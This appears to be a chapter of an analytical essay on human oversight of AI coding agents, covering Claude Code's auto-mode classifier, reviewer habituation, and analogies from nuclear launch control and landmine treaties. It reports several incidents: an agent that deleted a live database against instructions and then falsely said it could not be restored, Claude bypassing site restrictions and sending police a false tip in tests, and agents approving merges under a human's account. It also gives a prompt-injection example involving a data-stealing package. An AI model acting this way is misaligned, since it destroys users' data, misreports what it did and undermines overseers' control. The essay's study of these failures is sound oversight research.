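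Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In the terms used for weapons and aircraft, experienced users have moved from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". This interpretation is plausible and counts against the idea that experienced users simply stop caring.

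But the rise in interruptions is weak evidence that experienced users are watching for danger. Users who turn off the prompts can no longer reject them, so some interruptions merely replace rejections. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the change less enthusiastically than Anthropic, noting that experienced users do not intervene much more often. They let about 91% of turns run without interrupting.

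Experience may not explain the whole difference either. The study covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted the agent to have more autonomy from the start.

Some of the extra trust was probably deserved. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks Anthropic's staff gave it doubled, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. In a wider sample of actions by agents built on Claude, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. For ordinary work, people's trust may therefore have matched the agents' reliability, although success rates don't measure how often an agent does something harmful while completing a task.

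On-the-loop supervision also requires someone to be present. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, describes starting an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests for the morning. He usually runs three or four sessions at once. Across all use of Claude Code, the agent now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. Zhou could still review the finished code, but overnight only the classifier could have stopped a harmful command.

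Auto mode weakens another check that Anthropic had praised. In its February study, the company found that on complex tasks Claude paused to ask a question more often than people interrupted it, and called such pauses "an important kind of oversight". Auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. This is convenient for users who are asleep, but it also means the agent brings fewer doubtful decisions to a person.

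Anthropic concluded in February that rules requiring approval of every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It sells the agent, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but it later tested whether the approvals were catching any problems.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's August announcement reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The March engineering post had put the figure at 93%. Neither figure is enough to show that people have stopped reading the prompts, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. The classifier looks even more lenient than users if judged by approval rate, since it let through 99.6% of harmless actions in the March tests.

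Users accept only 61% of the plans Claude presents for approval, a lower rate than for permission prompts, so they clearly read some of what the agent shows them. The gap between the two rates exaggerates the difference in attention, though, because a plan gives users much more to disagree with. A user may reject a plan because they prefer another design, but a request to run the project's tests rarely involves a design choice.

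The case for auto mode is simpler in the 25% of sessions that start in bypass mode. Nobody was approving actions in those sessions, so a classifier that catches most dangerous ones is an obvious improvement. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode partly because engineers who were tired of prompts were moving towards bypass. But a new default mainly affects people who have never chosen a mode. Users who had chosen bypass as their default could keep it, while those who had left the prompts on lost them unless they switched back.

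### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out whether people notice a dangerous command. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study, and they worked in an environment built for it. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. The classifier judged the same commands.

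Testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table can be calculated from these numbers.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
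| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Keeping the human prompt as a second check would have helped very little here. If either the tester or the classifier could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, six more than the classifier alone. Testers caught about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, an even lower rate than they managed overall.

Testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. Habituation would produce this decline, which also fits older research on how people monitor machines that seldom fail. But habituation during the session doesn't explain why about 83% of the testers who saw the command early approved it. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from other work, failed to understand the command, or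 not cared what happened.

One weakness of the experiment is that the testers had no stake in the code. It was not their project, no colleague or customer would suffer, and the environment existed only for the study. With nothing worth keeping, they could reasonably approve a command that deleted everything to finish a paid task. A developer who sees the same command aimed at a company's live database has much more reason to stop, so 13.6% is probably too low an estimate for careful work on important systems.

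On the other hand, the study may overstate how many dangerous commands developers catch in practice. The testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. And a developer who has used the agent for months has seen thousands of prompts, far more than anyone sees in one session. Neither difference is enough to estimate the catch rate on real projects. Even if developers with something to lose caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch about 54%, still well below the classifier's rate.

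The classifier also let through 11 per cent of dangerous commands. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, pointed this out, although he accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He was more worried about prompt injection, and wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. His example was an instruction to use a package to download some files before running a project's tests, when the package secretly steals data. A classifier would treat the command as normal preparation, and a person probably would too.

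### Why the flagged sessions prove less

Anthropic's other main comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and also graded how clearly the user had asked for the action. Harm of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

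Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved developers with real projects to lose. But the developers weren't randomly assigned to a mode. Auto mode was optional at the time, and Anthropic was advising people to review high-stakes work themselves. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will have more serious accidents because the work in them is more dangerous, even if people check it well.

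The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode produced ten seriously harmful sessions out of 10,000. If the systems flagged 160 manual sessions, the harmful ones would make up 6.3% of them. If the systems flagged 417 auto mode sessions, perhaps because the classifier's blocks drew attention to harmless cases, the ten harmful ones would make up 2.4%. These figures would match Anthropic's even though the two modes were equally safe. There is no reason to think this happened, but the comparison cannot rule it out.

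Anthropic could have avoided the problem by starting a random half of new users in auto mode and the other half in manual mode, then counting serious accidents in all their sessions. Software companies often test new features this way. The finding that auto mode users on business plans produce about 25% more pull requests has the same problem, since productive developers may have been quicker to adopt auto mode.

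### Judging a classifier against tired reviewers

Anthropic wanted to learn whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. Its own design was partly responsible for how that user behaved, because Claude Code asked about nearly everything and people got used to approving almost every request. Anthropic then measured how poorly they reviewed and used the result as a reason to stop asking them, although habituation is normally a warning that supervision has failed. A company could justify removing almost any safeguard this way by first making it so tedious that people ignore it.

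Anthropic can reply, with good reason, that almost nobody reads the hundredth command as closely as the first, so comparing the classifier with such a careful reviewer would protect nobody. Users had already written broad allow-rules or turned the prompts off. If the choice is between a classifier and a developer who approves 97% of requests, keeping the prompts to honor the commitment would leave people less safe while letting everyone believe that a human was in control. Anthropic also kept manual mode for anyone who does read the prompts.

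This reply justifies replacing the old prompts, but it does not show that people have to stop reviewing actions altogether, because Anthropic compared only asking about nearly everything with asking about almost nothing. Software could instead approve routine actions and send the rest to a person. Zhou had begun building such a program at Nuro. It approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a colleague over Slack, a workplace messaging service. He shelved it when Anthropic released auto mode.

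Anthropic's own figures suggest that a system that asks people about only the actions a classifier flags could work. The first pass of Anthropic's classifier flagged about one harmless action in 12 and missed fewer dangerous ones than the complete system did. People would get far fewer prompts, each more likely to concern a dangerous action, and users do object when the agent shows them a plan. They might still grow careless, since most of the flagged actions would be harmless. Testing this would have required a third group of testers, a small addition to the research. But the system would have kept interrupting people, and Anthropic wanted the agent to work for hours without stopping.

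The August decision had more evidence behind it than most changes of this kind. Before changing the default, Anthropic measured that the classifier missed about an eighth as many dangerous commands as the testers did. The decision still fell short of a full evidence gate, because Anthropic ran the comparison and judged the result itself, and never published a miss rate above which it would delay the change. The testers, who caught one dangerous command in seven, were also a weaker baseline than the pilots British regulators used for automatic landing. The regulators required the system to be about ten times as safe as those pilots, who had practised landing and whose lives depended on it.

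### Incidents and reversals

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, an online coding service. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. It deleted his live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then reported that he could not restore the database, but Lemkin recovered the data himself.

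His instruction resembled a permission rule, but it was only a message in a conversation, and the software did not enforce it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised. The company began separating development databases from live ones and worked on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. A permission prompt might have saved Lemkin's data if he had read it, but separate databases protect data without relying on the user to read a prompt.

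Anthropic's own reversal concerned the internet access it gave its models during testing. In late August 2026, after earlier incidents, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a new classifier for its evaluations. If a model tried to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly reached the internet, the classifier would block the action, end the task and alert a person. On 9 October the company disclosed more cases, in which Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions, both in tests and in internal use (Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026)). Claude had also exploited basic software flaws to run commands, and some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies (Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026)).

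Anthropic had its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, with little human supervision. On 18 July, the model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The public learned of it nearly 12 weeks later. A person who had to approve each form might well have approved this one too without checking it, but a test environment with no connection to the real site would have prevented the submission.

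Anthropic took roughly that course. *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026) reported that the company cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could guarantee control of its agents. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reported that the company also acknowledged its alignment training, which teaches models to behave as intended, was not yet sufficient for skills such as web search and operating a computer. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced auto mode as the default in most Claude apps. The two decisions can be consistent, because the classifier is meant to catch what training misses. But the October disclosure made the missing test results for those apps more important.

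Suspending internet access was fairly easy because the evaluations were Anthropic's own and no customer lost a feature. Auto mode would be harder to give up. Anthropic can turn it off from its servers, which makes new sessions start in manual mode, but users would then have to approve each command again, and few of them were reading the prompts before. The built-in fallback has the same weakness because Claude Code returns the decision to the user after three blocks in a row, when the agent may be pushing towards something harmful. Users might pay more attention to a prompt that appears so rarely, but Anthropic has not published a test of whether they do.

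## Human review of code written by AI agents

When a coding agent works without permission prompts, as Claude Code now does by default in auto mode, the main human check moves to the end of the job, when a developer reviews the finished change before it joins the shared code. Some companies promise this review to their customers and auditors. In the most detailed study of these reviewers, they approved agents' code more often and commented on it less as they gained experience with it. Research on bugs has found no matching decline in quality, so some of the extra trust was probably deserved. A more basic weakness in the promise is that a recorded approval may not have come from a person.

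### What a reviewer is meant to catch

To open a pull request, the author makes changes on a separate branch and describes them. Automated tests run on the changes. Reviewers see the old and new lines together and can comment, ask for changes or approve. Once the change meets the project's conditions, somebody merges it into the main code. An agent can do all of the author's work. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) describes an agent that opens a pull request, adds its changes and then asks for a review.

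Reviewers look for mistakes that the tests miss, such as security holes or code that solves the wrong problem. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) points out that review also spreads knowledge of the code through the team and trains newcomers. An automated reviewer could find as many bugs as a person and still leave a team that doesn't understand its own software. In the blog posts and forum threads the paper analysed, programmers complained that agents' code looks polished even when it is wrong, and that no author can explain the thinking behind it.

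Review has a clear advantage over permission prompts because the reviewer sees the whole change, can take time over it, and can reject it before it does any harm. But rejecting a change does not undo anything the agent did while working, such as deleting a live database.

### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses data from January to July 2025 in AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that coding agents submitted to popular GitHub projects. The study covers the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, a total of 11,429 reviews, and splits each person's reviews into an early and a late period.

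| Measure | Earlier | Later | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 30.1% | 36.8% | Each reviewer's early and late periods |
| Median time from opening to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | Each reviewer's early and late periods |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last tenth of pooled reviews |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last tenth of pooled reviews |

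Many reviews contain only comments, and one pull request can go through several reviews before someone approves it, so an approval rate of 30% does not mean that reviewers rejected the other 70%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change.

Yu and colleagues also report a much larger rise of 14.5 percentage points, from 27.9% to 42.4%. They pooled everyone's reviews, sorted them by how many reviews the person had already done, and compared the first tenth of the pool with the last. The last tenth can come mostly from the busiest reviewers, because people who did only ten reviews have no later ones to include. If a strict reviewer approves 20% of changes and stops after ten reviews, while a lenient one approves 45% and does 200, their combined approval rate is 32.5% over the first ten reviews each and 45% after that, although neither has changed.

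The paired figure of 6.7 points is more reliable because every reviewer appears in both halves. The rise was still 6.1 points when Yu and colleagues gave each reviewer equal weight. Much of the gap between the paired figure and the other figure may arise because the other one compares the first and last tenths instead of the two halves. A steady rise that produced 6.7 points between the halves would produce about 12 between those tenths.

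To check whether reviewers had become more lenient in general, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January, reviewers approved agents' code 30.7% of the time and human code 37.8% of the time. By June, the rate for human code had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents' code. It fell further in July, but that month's figure is based on only 207 reviews. General leniency therefore does not explain the rise in approvals of agents' code. However, the comparison does not follow individual reviewers, and the mix of work may have changed. If developers gave agents more of the easy jobs, people would have been left with the harder ones.

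### Earned trust, workload or habituation

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approval rates. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was good (calibrated trust). They may have had a growing backlog, so that they took longer to reach each pull request and then tended to approve it. Or they may have stopped looking closely after many uneventful approvals (habituation). Yu and colleagues favour habituation under a growing workload, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that reviewers who had only come to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as thoroughly as before.

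The number of comments is a poor measure of inspection, which weakens that argument. Better code gives a careful reviewer less to comment on, so approvals would also rise and comments fall if reviewers had good reason to trust the agents. The longer waits are also ambiguous, because they include the time before anyone opened the pull request. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, which suggests that steady improvement in the agents isn't the whole explanation, but experience could make reviewers either justifiably more trusting or more careless.

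The rise was clearest for GitHub's Copilot, at 9.1 points. The changes for Devin, Codex and Cursor were small enough to be due to chance.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of whether the agents' code improved over time. If it did, reviewers were right to approve more of it. In Anthropic's test of whether people notice dangerous commands, the researchers planted the commands, so they could count the ones people missed. The pull requests Yu and colleagues studied had no planted faults, so nobody knows how many bad changes the reviewers let through.

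### Bugs, reverts and security flaws

In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) come closest to providing the missing measure. They compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number of human ones in popular Python projects, using later bug fixes to trace each bug back to the change that had introduced it. When they divided each project's period of agent use into four quarters, a smaller share of agent pull requests than of human ones had introduced a bug in every quarter, but the difference was tiny and statistically significant only in the last.

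The share for agents also fell over time, mostly between the second and third quarters. Some of that fall may not be real, because users had less time to find bugs in the latest changes. The same is true of human changes from that quarter, so it does not undermine the comparison between agents and people.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied nearly the same months of the AIDev collection as Yu and colleagues. He measured how often developers reverted, or undid, a change within 90 days of merging it. The rate was 11.5% for human pull requests, 6.1% for Codex and 14.5% for Devin, while Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were close to the human rate. He also searched for patterns that often indicate security flaws, such as a password written into the code, and found them in 2.9% of agent pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. Claude Code's rate was higher, at 9.5%, but its pull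 requests were several times as large as the other agents'.

These results would justify trusting most agents about as much as a human colleague. By June 2025, reviewers were approving agents' code more readily than people's, and the results give less support for that, except perhaps in the case of Codex. Approval of Copilot's code rose most, but its revert rate was 12.5%, slightly higher than the rate for human code. That difference could be due to chance.

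Datasets of pull requests also miss much of agents' work. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, found 850,157 commits (saved sets of changes) by Claude Code in public projects, while AIDev contains only 5,137 of its pull requests. Developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. But they reverted 1.4% of commits by OpenHands, another agent, against 1.0% of human commits in that comparison.

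Other researchers are more worried. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) followed 302,600 AI-written commits in 6,299 projects and found hidden maintenance burdens that it says call for stronger quality checks. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) found that agents' bug fixes frequently introduced new quality problems, and that most of the differences between agents came from the size of their changes. These problems matter, but counting them does not show whether people would have introduced fewer. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had an outage because of AI code. That figure has the same limitation, because a company that merges thousands of AI-written changes could have one outage even if the code is better than its programmers'.

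On balance, the evidence suggests that lighter review had not caused an obvious rise in bugs in popular open-source projects by late 2025. It does not show that review had become unnecessary, because the bug and revert figures for pull requests cover only code that projects accepted after reviewers had the chance to remove faults. A better test would compare how many bugs later appeared in the changes each reviewer approved early and in those the same reviewer approved late.

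### How much reviewing people still do

Agarwal and colleagues found that in mid-2025, projects merged more than half of agents' pull requests without any human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones. This trend can be consistent with *Habituation at the Gate*, though it seems to contradict it, because that paper covers how readily reviewers approved changes, while Agarwal and colleagues looked at whether anybody reviewed them. Projects may have started reviewing more changes while experienced reviewers looked at each one less closely.

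In 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who checked the code was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% for human pull requests. That developer asked for the code rather than writing it, and may share the agent's misunderstanding of the task. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' code gets more independent review than human code if this developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

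Much of the remaining review is automated. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from AI agents, and its counts imply that about 13,000 had any recorded review. Software alone reviewed 59% of those, people alone reviewed 10%, and both reviewed the rest. These figures may understate human review, since a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment.

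Reviewing AI-written code seems to take people more work than reviewing human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. Some open-source projects have responded by allowing AI help only if contributors disclose it and a person stays involved and accountable. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that researchers have linked such rules to more disclosure and fuller review discussions, though the projects that adopt them may already have been more careful.

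### Amazon's disputed tightening

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, one of which stopped shoppers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a note to staff from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure. Treadwell wrote that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for generative AI, and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Fortune (2026) reported that more senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes.

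Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied that its AI tools were to blame for an earlier interruption to its cloud service, which it attributed to misconfigured access permissions, according to GeekWire.

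Treadwell's note is good evidence that at least one senior manager wanted more checks on AI-assisted work. Amazon's denial makes it much less certain that the sign-off rule took effect, or that faulty AI-written code was the reason for it. Closer code review might not have prevented the wiki incident, because the engineer was acting on wrong information.

### Approvals without a person

Others have moved away from human review. In July 2026 Robert C. Martin, who wrote the programming guide *Clean Code*, said he no longer read his agents' code because that was the only way to benefit from their speed. He relied on a large set of tests and quality checks instead. Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, was sceptical at first but conceded that human reviewers have always missed bugs. He also notes that Martin has since backed away from part of this method. Tests apply the same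 standard to every change, which human reviewers may not, but they catch only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to test for.

The volume of code makes this choice harder to avoid. Anthropic reports merging more than 30,000 changes a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take 625 people working eight hours a day. Anthropic's review agents comment on nearly every internal pull request but do not approve them.

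Since September 2026, GitHub has let customers count its Copilot reviewer's approvals towards the number a project requires, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is off by default, so a team has to explicitly choose to use it.

Bashi AI, a London start-up that builds credit-analysis software, was preparing for a security audit and offered code review by someone other than the author as evidence of control. From 3 October 2026, GitHub enforced this rule on the company's main code. All 263 merges over the next two weeks, excluding routine bot updates, had the required approval. But Manji (2026) found in *Who Approved This?* that for 71 of them, or 27%, the only approval was one that an AI agent had submitted through his account.

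Manji was the company's technical lead, and his agents reviewed colleagues' code, submitted approvals and merged changes under his name. The agents passed on some decisions that he had made and made others themselves. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals by Manji for all 71 changes, and he kept no record of which decisions were his, so nobody can now work out how many of the changes a person had approved.

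Bashi AI's experience shows that a company can tighten its review rule and satisfy it on every merge while losing track of whether a person made the decision. The company has only three engineers, so its case does not show how common this is. Manji had set up the agents to work this way so that he could run many at once, which explains the result without habituation. He proposes giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from named people. Three days after his study period ended, the company had not yet made these changes, and agents were still acting through his account.

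## What makes a commitment last

Several features might make a commitment to human control last: technical enforcement, wording that outsiders can check, an outside body that can refuse a change, public disclosure of waivers, evidence gates, incident reporting, and defenders with bargaining power. Bashi AI had technical enforcement, since GitHub's software applied its review rule to every merge, but the rule counted approvals without checking whether a person had made them. Human control of nuclear launch is probably the strongest commitment of this kind, yet it has few of these features.

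### Binding oneself in advance

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party to a conflict can gain by giving up options. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has to believe it will fight. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster applied a similar idea to people who expect their own judgment to fail. Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he will want to steer towards the Sirens once he hears them sing.

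In both examples, something other than willpower keeps the commitment in place. Google's promise not to build AI for weapons had no such support, so the company could drop it by editing a web page. Elster later became more cautious about applying the idea to politics, stressing in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that people who write constitutions often try to bind their rivals and successors rather than themselves. Commitments to human control may be stronger when one group binds another, as pilots' unions bind airlines and Congress can bind the Pentagon.

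A rule can also last too long. United Airlines kept a third person in its 737 cockpits for years under union pressure, and the accident record later showed no clear benefit. A commitment is worth keeping only if it still protects someone, which is a reason to allow revisions based on evidence.

### Checks, refusals and waivers

A promise to keep a human in the loop is harder to check than the two-pilot rule because, as an essay in Providence points out, people seldom say which loop they mean. A fighter pilot who uses the AMRAAM, a US air-to-air missile, picks out a hostile aircraft on radar and fires. The missile then finds the target with its own radar and calculates how to hit it. A person is in the loop if the loop includes the decision to fire, but not if it covers only the missile's flight.

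A body with the power to refuse a system also needs accurate information about it. California could bar Waymo from freeways because it controlled the company's permits and knew about the repeated mistakes. The FAA had just as much power over the 737 MAX, but it approved MCAS based on an outdated figure. Incident reporting can supply this information if the people who see mistakes have a reason to report them. NASA has collected confidential reports from US aviation since 1976, and the FAA generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation. Officers who contribute to the record of military near misses that the Senate committee proposed might need similar protection.

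The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Coons and Reed, has a stricter procedure for weapons that nobody continuously monitors than Directive 3000.09, which allows open-ended waivers of senior review. To exempt such a weapon from the bill's general requirements, the secretary would have to review it and find it safer and more reliable for its task than approved weapons under constant supervision. The secretary would then have to notify the congressional defence committees, any of which could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. The bill thus requires evidence and disclosure and gives people outside the department a veto, although the secretary would make the comparison and the bill doesn't say how much safer the weapon must be.

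Other parts of the same bill are looser. In a conflict, an official could waive an updated legal review "for longer than one year", with no end date. Ordinary approvals, by contrast, would lapse after three years, so someone would have to re-examine an old weapon.

Someone must also want to use these powers. Pilots can strike to keep a second pilot in the cockpit, but pedestrians in Tempe had no comparable leverage over Uber, and civilians who live near a target have none over the air force that bombs it.

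### Locks and promises on nuclear weapons

In December 1960, members of Congress touring NATO bases found allied aircraft on alert with US nuclear bombs attached and little more than a US sentry to stop an unauthorised takeoff. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for the weapons in Europe. The locks keep a weapon from being armed until someone enters a code, and later models disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. A crew without the code cannot use the weapon, however urgent the situation seems to them.

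The armed forces have not always welcomed such locks. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command kept the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the locks were in place for years but restrained no one. Britain never fitted coded locks to its submarine missiles and relies on the crews' discipline.

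A coded lock shows that whoever sent the code authorised the launch, but a computer could send the code too. Governments have responded to that possibility with promises. The main US promises cover different things, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

| Statement | What people must control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US posture review, October 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Policy |
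| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Joint political statement |
| US defence act for 2025 | Human actions in carrying out the president's decisions | Law, but worded as a policy that AI "should not compromise" |
| US report to treaty members, May 2026 | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Policy |
| Senate committee's bill for 2027 | The decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Would be a legal ban on using AI for this |

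The *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* made the broadest of these promises because it also covered the information that reaches the president. A Soviet false alarm shows why that matters. On 26 September 1983, a satellite system reported that five US missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the warning to be false and reported it that way. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered it. If he had passed it on as real, a person would still have decided whether to launch, but with bad information and only minutes to think.

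The Trump administration's 2026 version still covers informing the president but leaves out the words "all actions critical to", so it is less clear whether a person must take part in each important step or only somewhere in the process. The Arms Control Association treats the statement as a reaffirmation, and the change may mean nothing.

The ban proposed for 2027 would be the first of these commitments written as a prohibition. The Coons and Reed version would bar the secretary from using AI for the decision to initiate a launch, and the bill's exemptions and waivers would not apply to that rule. But the ban would cover less than the 2022 policy does. Liang reports that the committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to also ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. A president could therefore order a launch using a target list that software had drawn up and a warning that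 software had confirmed, and still comply with the ban.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that US missiles could kill them before they had time to order a response. The Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, was meant to guarantee retaliation even if that happened. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes it largely from interviews with Soviet officers, including Valery Yarynich, who had worked on the system. Leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and contact with the high command was lost, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets that would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

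Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version with no officers in the bunker, and by this account the leadership rejected it. Other accounts describe Perimeter as able to act without human involvement, and nobody outside Russia can inspect it. Yarynich argued that Perimeter made war less likely, because a leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait instead of launching at once. That may be true, but the officers in the bunker would have had to decide under terrible conditions, with almost no information about who had attacked or why.

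US planners had faced the same problem in the 1950s. President Eisenhower gave certain commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. Both governments feared losing the ability to retaliate and, as far as is known, both passed the decision to other people rather than to a machine. These cases are the best tests the commitment has had, because both governments had a strong reason to automate.

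### Why the nuclear commitment has held

The written promises cannot explain why people have kept control of nuclear launch, because the clearest of them date from 2022, when people had already controlled these weapons for more than 75 years. The promises are also vague. The Arms Control Association notes that the nuclear powers have no agreed definitions and no active talks on how to enforce the principle. In its 2026 statement, Russia says that human judgment plays "a decisive role", which could describe many arrangements. No outside body can block a change to these controls or check whether one has happened.

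A better explanation is that few people in power have wanted to break the promise. A leader who lets a machine decide whether to launch gives up the most important power of the office, and a mistake could destroy the leader's own country. Requiring human approval has caused little inconvenience, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. An attack drone's operator may lose a target while waiting for approval, but a nuclear command gains nothing in peacetime by removing the president from the decision. Approval also can't become a habit when nobody has had to give it.

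In 2019 two US defence scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, dissented, arguing that shrinking warning times might require an automated American system that could launch a response. Pentagon officials rejected the idea. If warning times keep shrinking, more people may find it attractive, and whether the promise lasts would then depend much more on how well it is made. Coded locks would help by limiting the power to launch to whoever holds the codes, but only policy prevents those codes from being given to a machine.

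### Leaving the landmine treaty

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 shows what can happen to a legal ban when governments want to break it. It prohibits members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines, which explode when someone steps on or comes near them. A mine is a simple example of a weapon that kills without anyone choosing the victim. More than 160 countries had joined by 2025.

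In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Russia had never joined the treaty and had laid mines across much of Ukraine. The five governments said their armies needed the same freedom as Russia's to defend their borders. Finland's parliament voted for withdrawal by 157 to 18. The withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026.

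The governments gave more weight to defence because the threat had changed, not because they had found mines to be less dangerous to civilians than they thought in 1997. That may be reasonable for a small country beside a large and aggressive neighbour, but it means binding law did not hold when members felt most exposed.

The treaty did control how the five countries left. A member must explain its reasons to the other members and the UN Security Council, then wait six months. If it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. This clause is close to Elster's rope because it binds a country most tightly when the temptation to leave is greatest. All five countries left while at peace. Ukraine, which was at war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation, and other members objected that the treaty does not allow suspension.

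None of the five commitments weakened quietly, since each government openly decided to end its own. Six months' notice and public votes also gave opponents time to argue against withdrawal. The treaty did not make the commitment permanent, but it led to more delay and explanation than Google's pledge on weapons did.

### Fake threats in airport screening

A law can keep a person in the process without making that person pay attention. Airport security has faced this problem for decades, because screeners look at thousands of X-ray images and almost never see a bomb. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools among other objects in simulated bags. Volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

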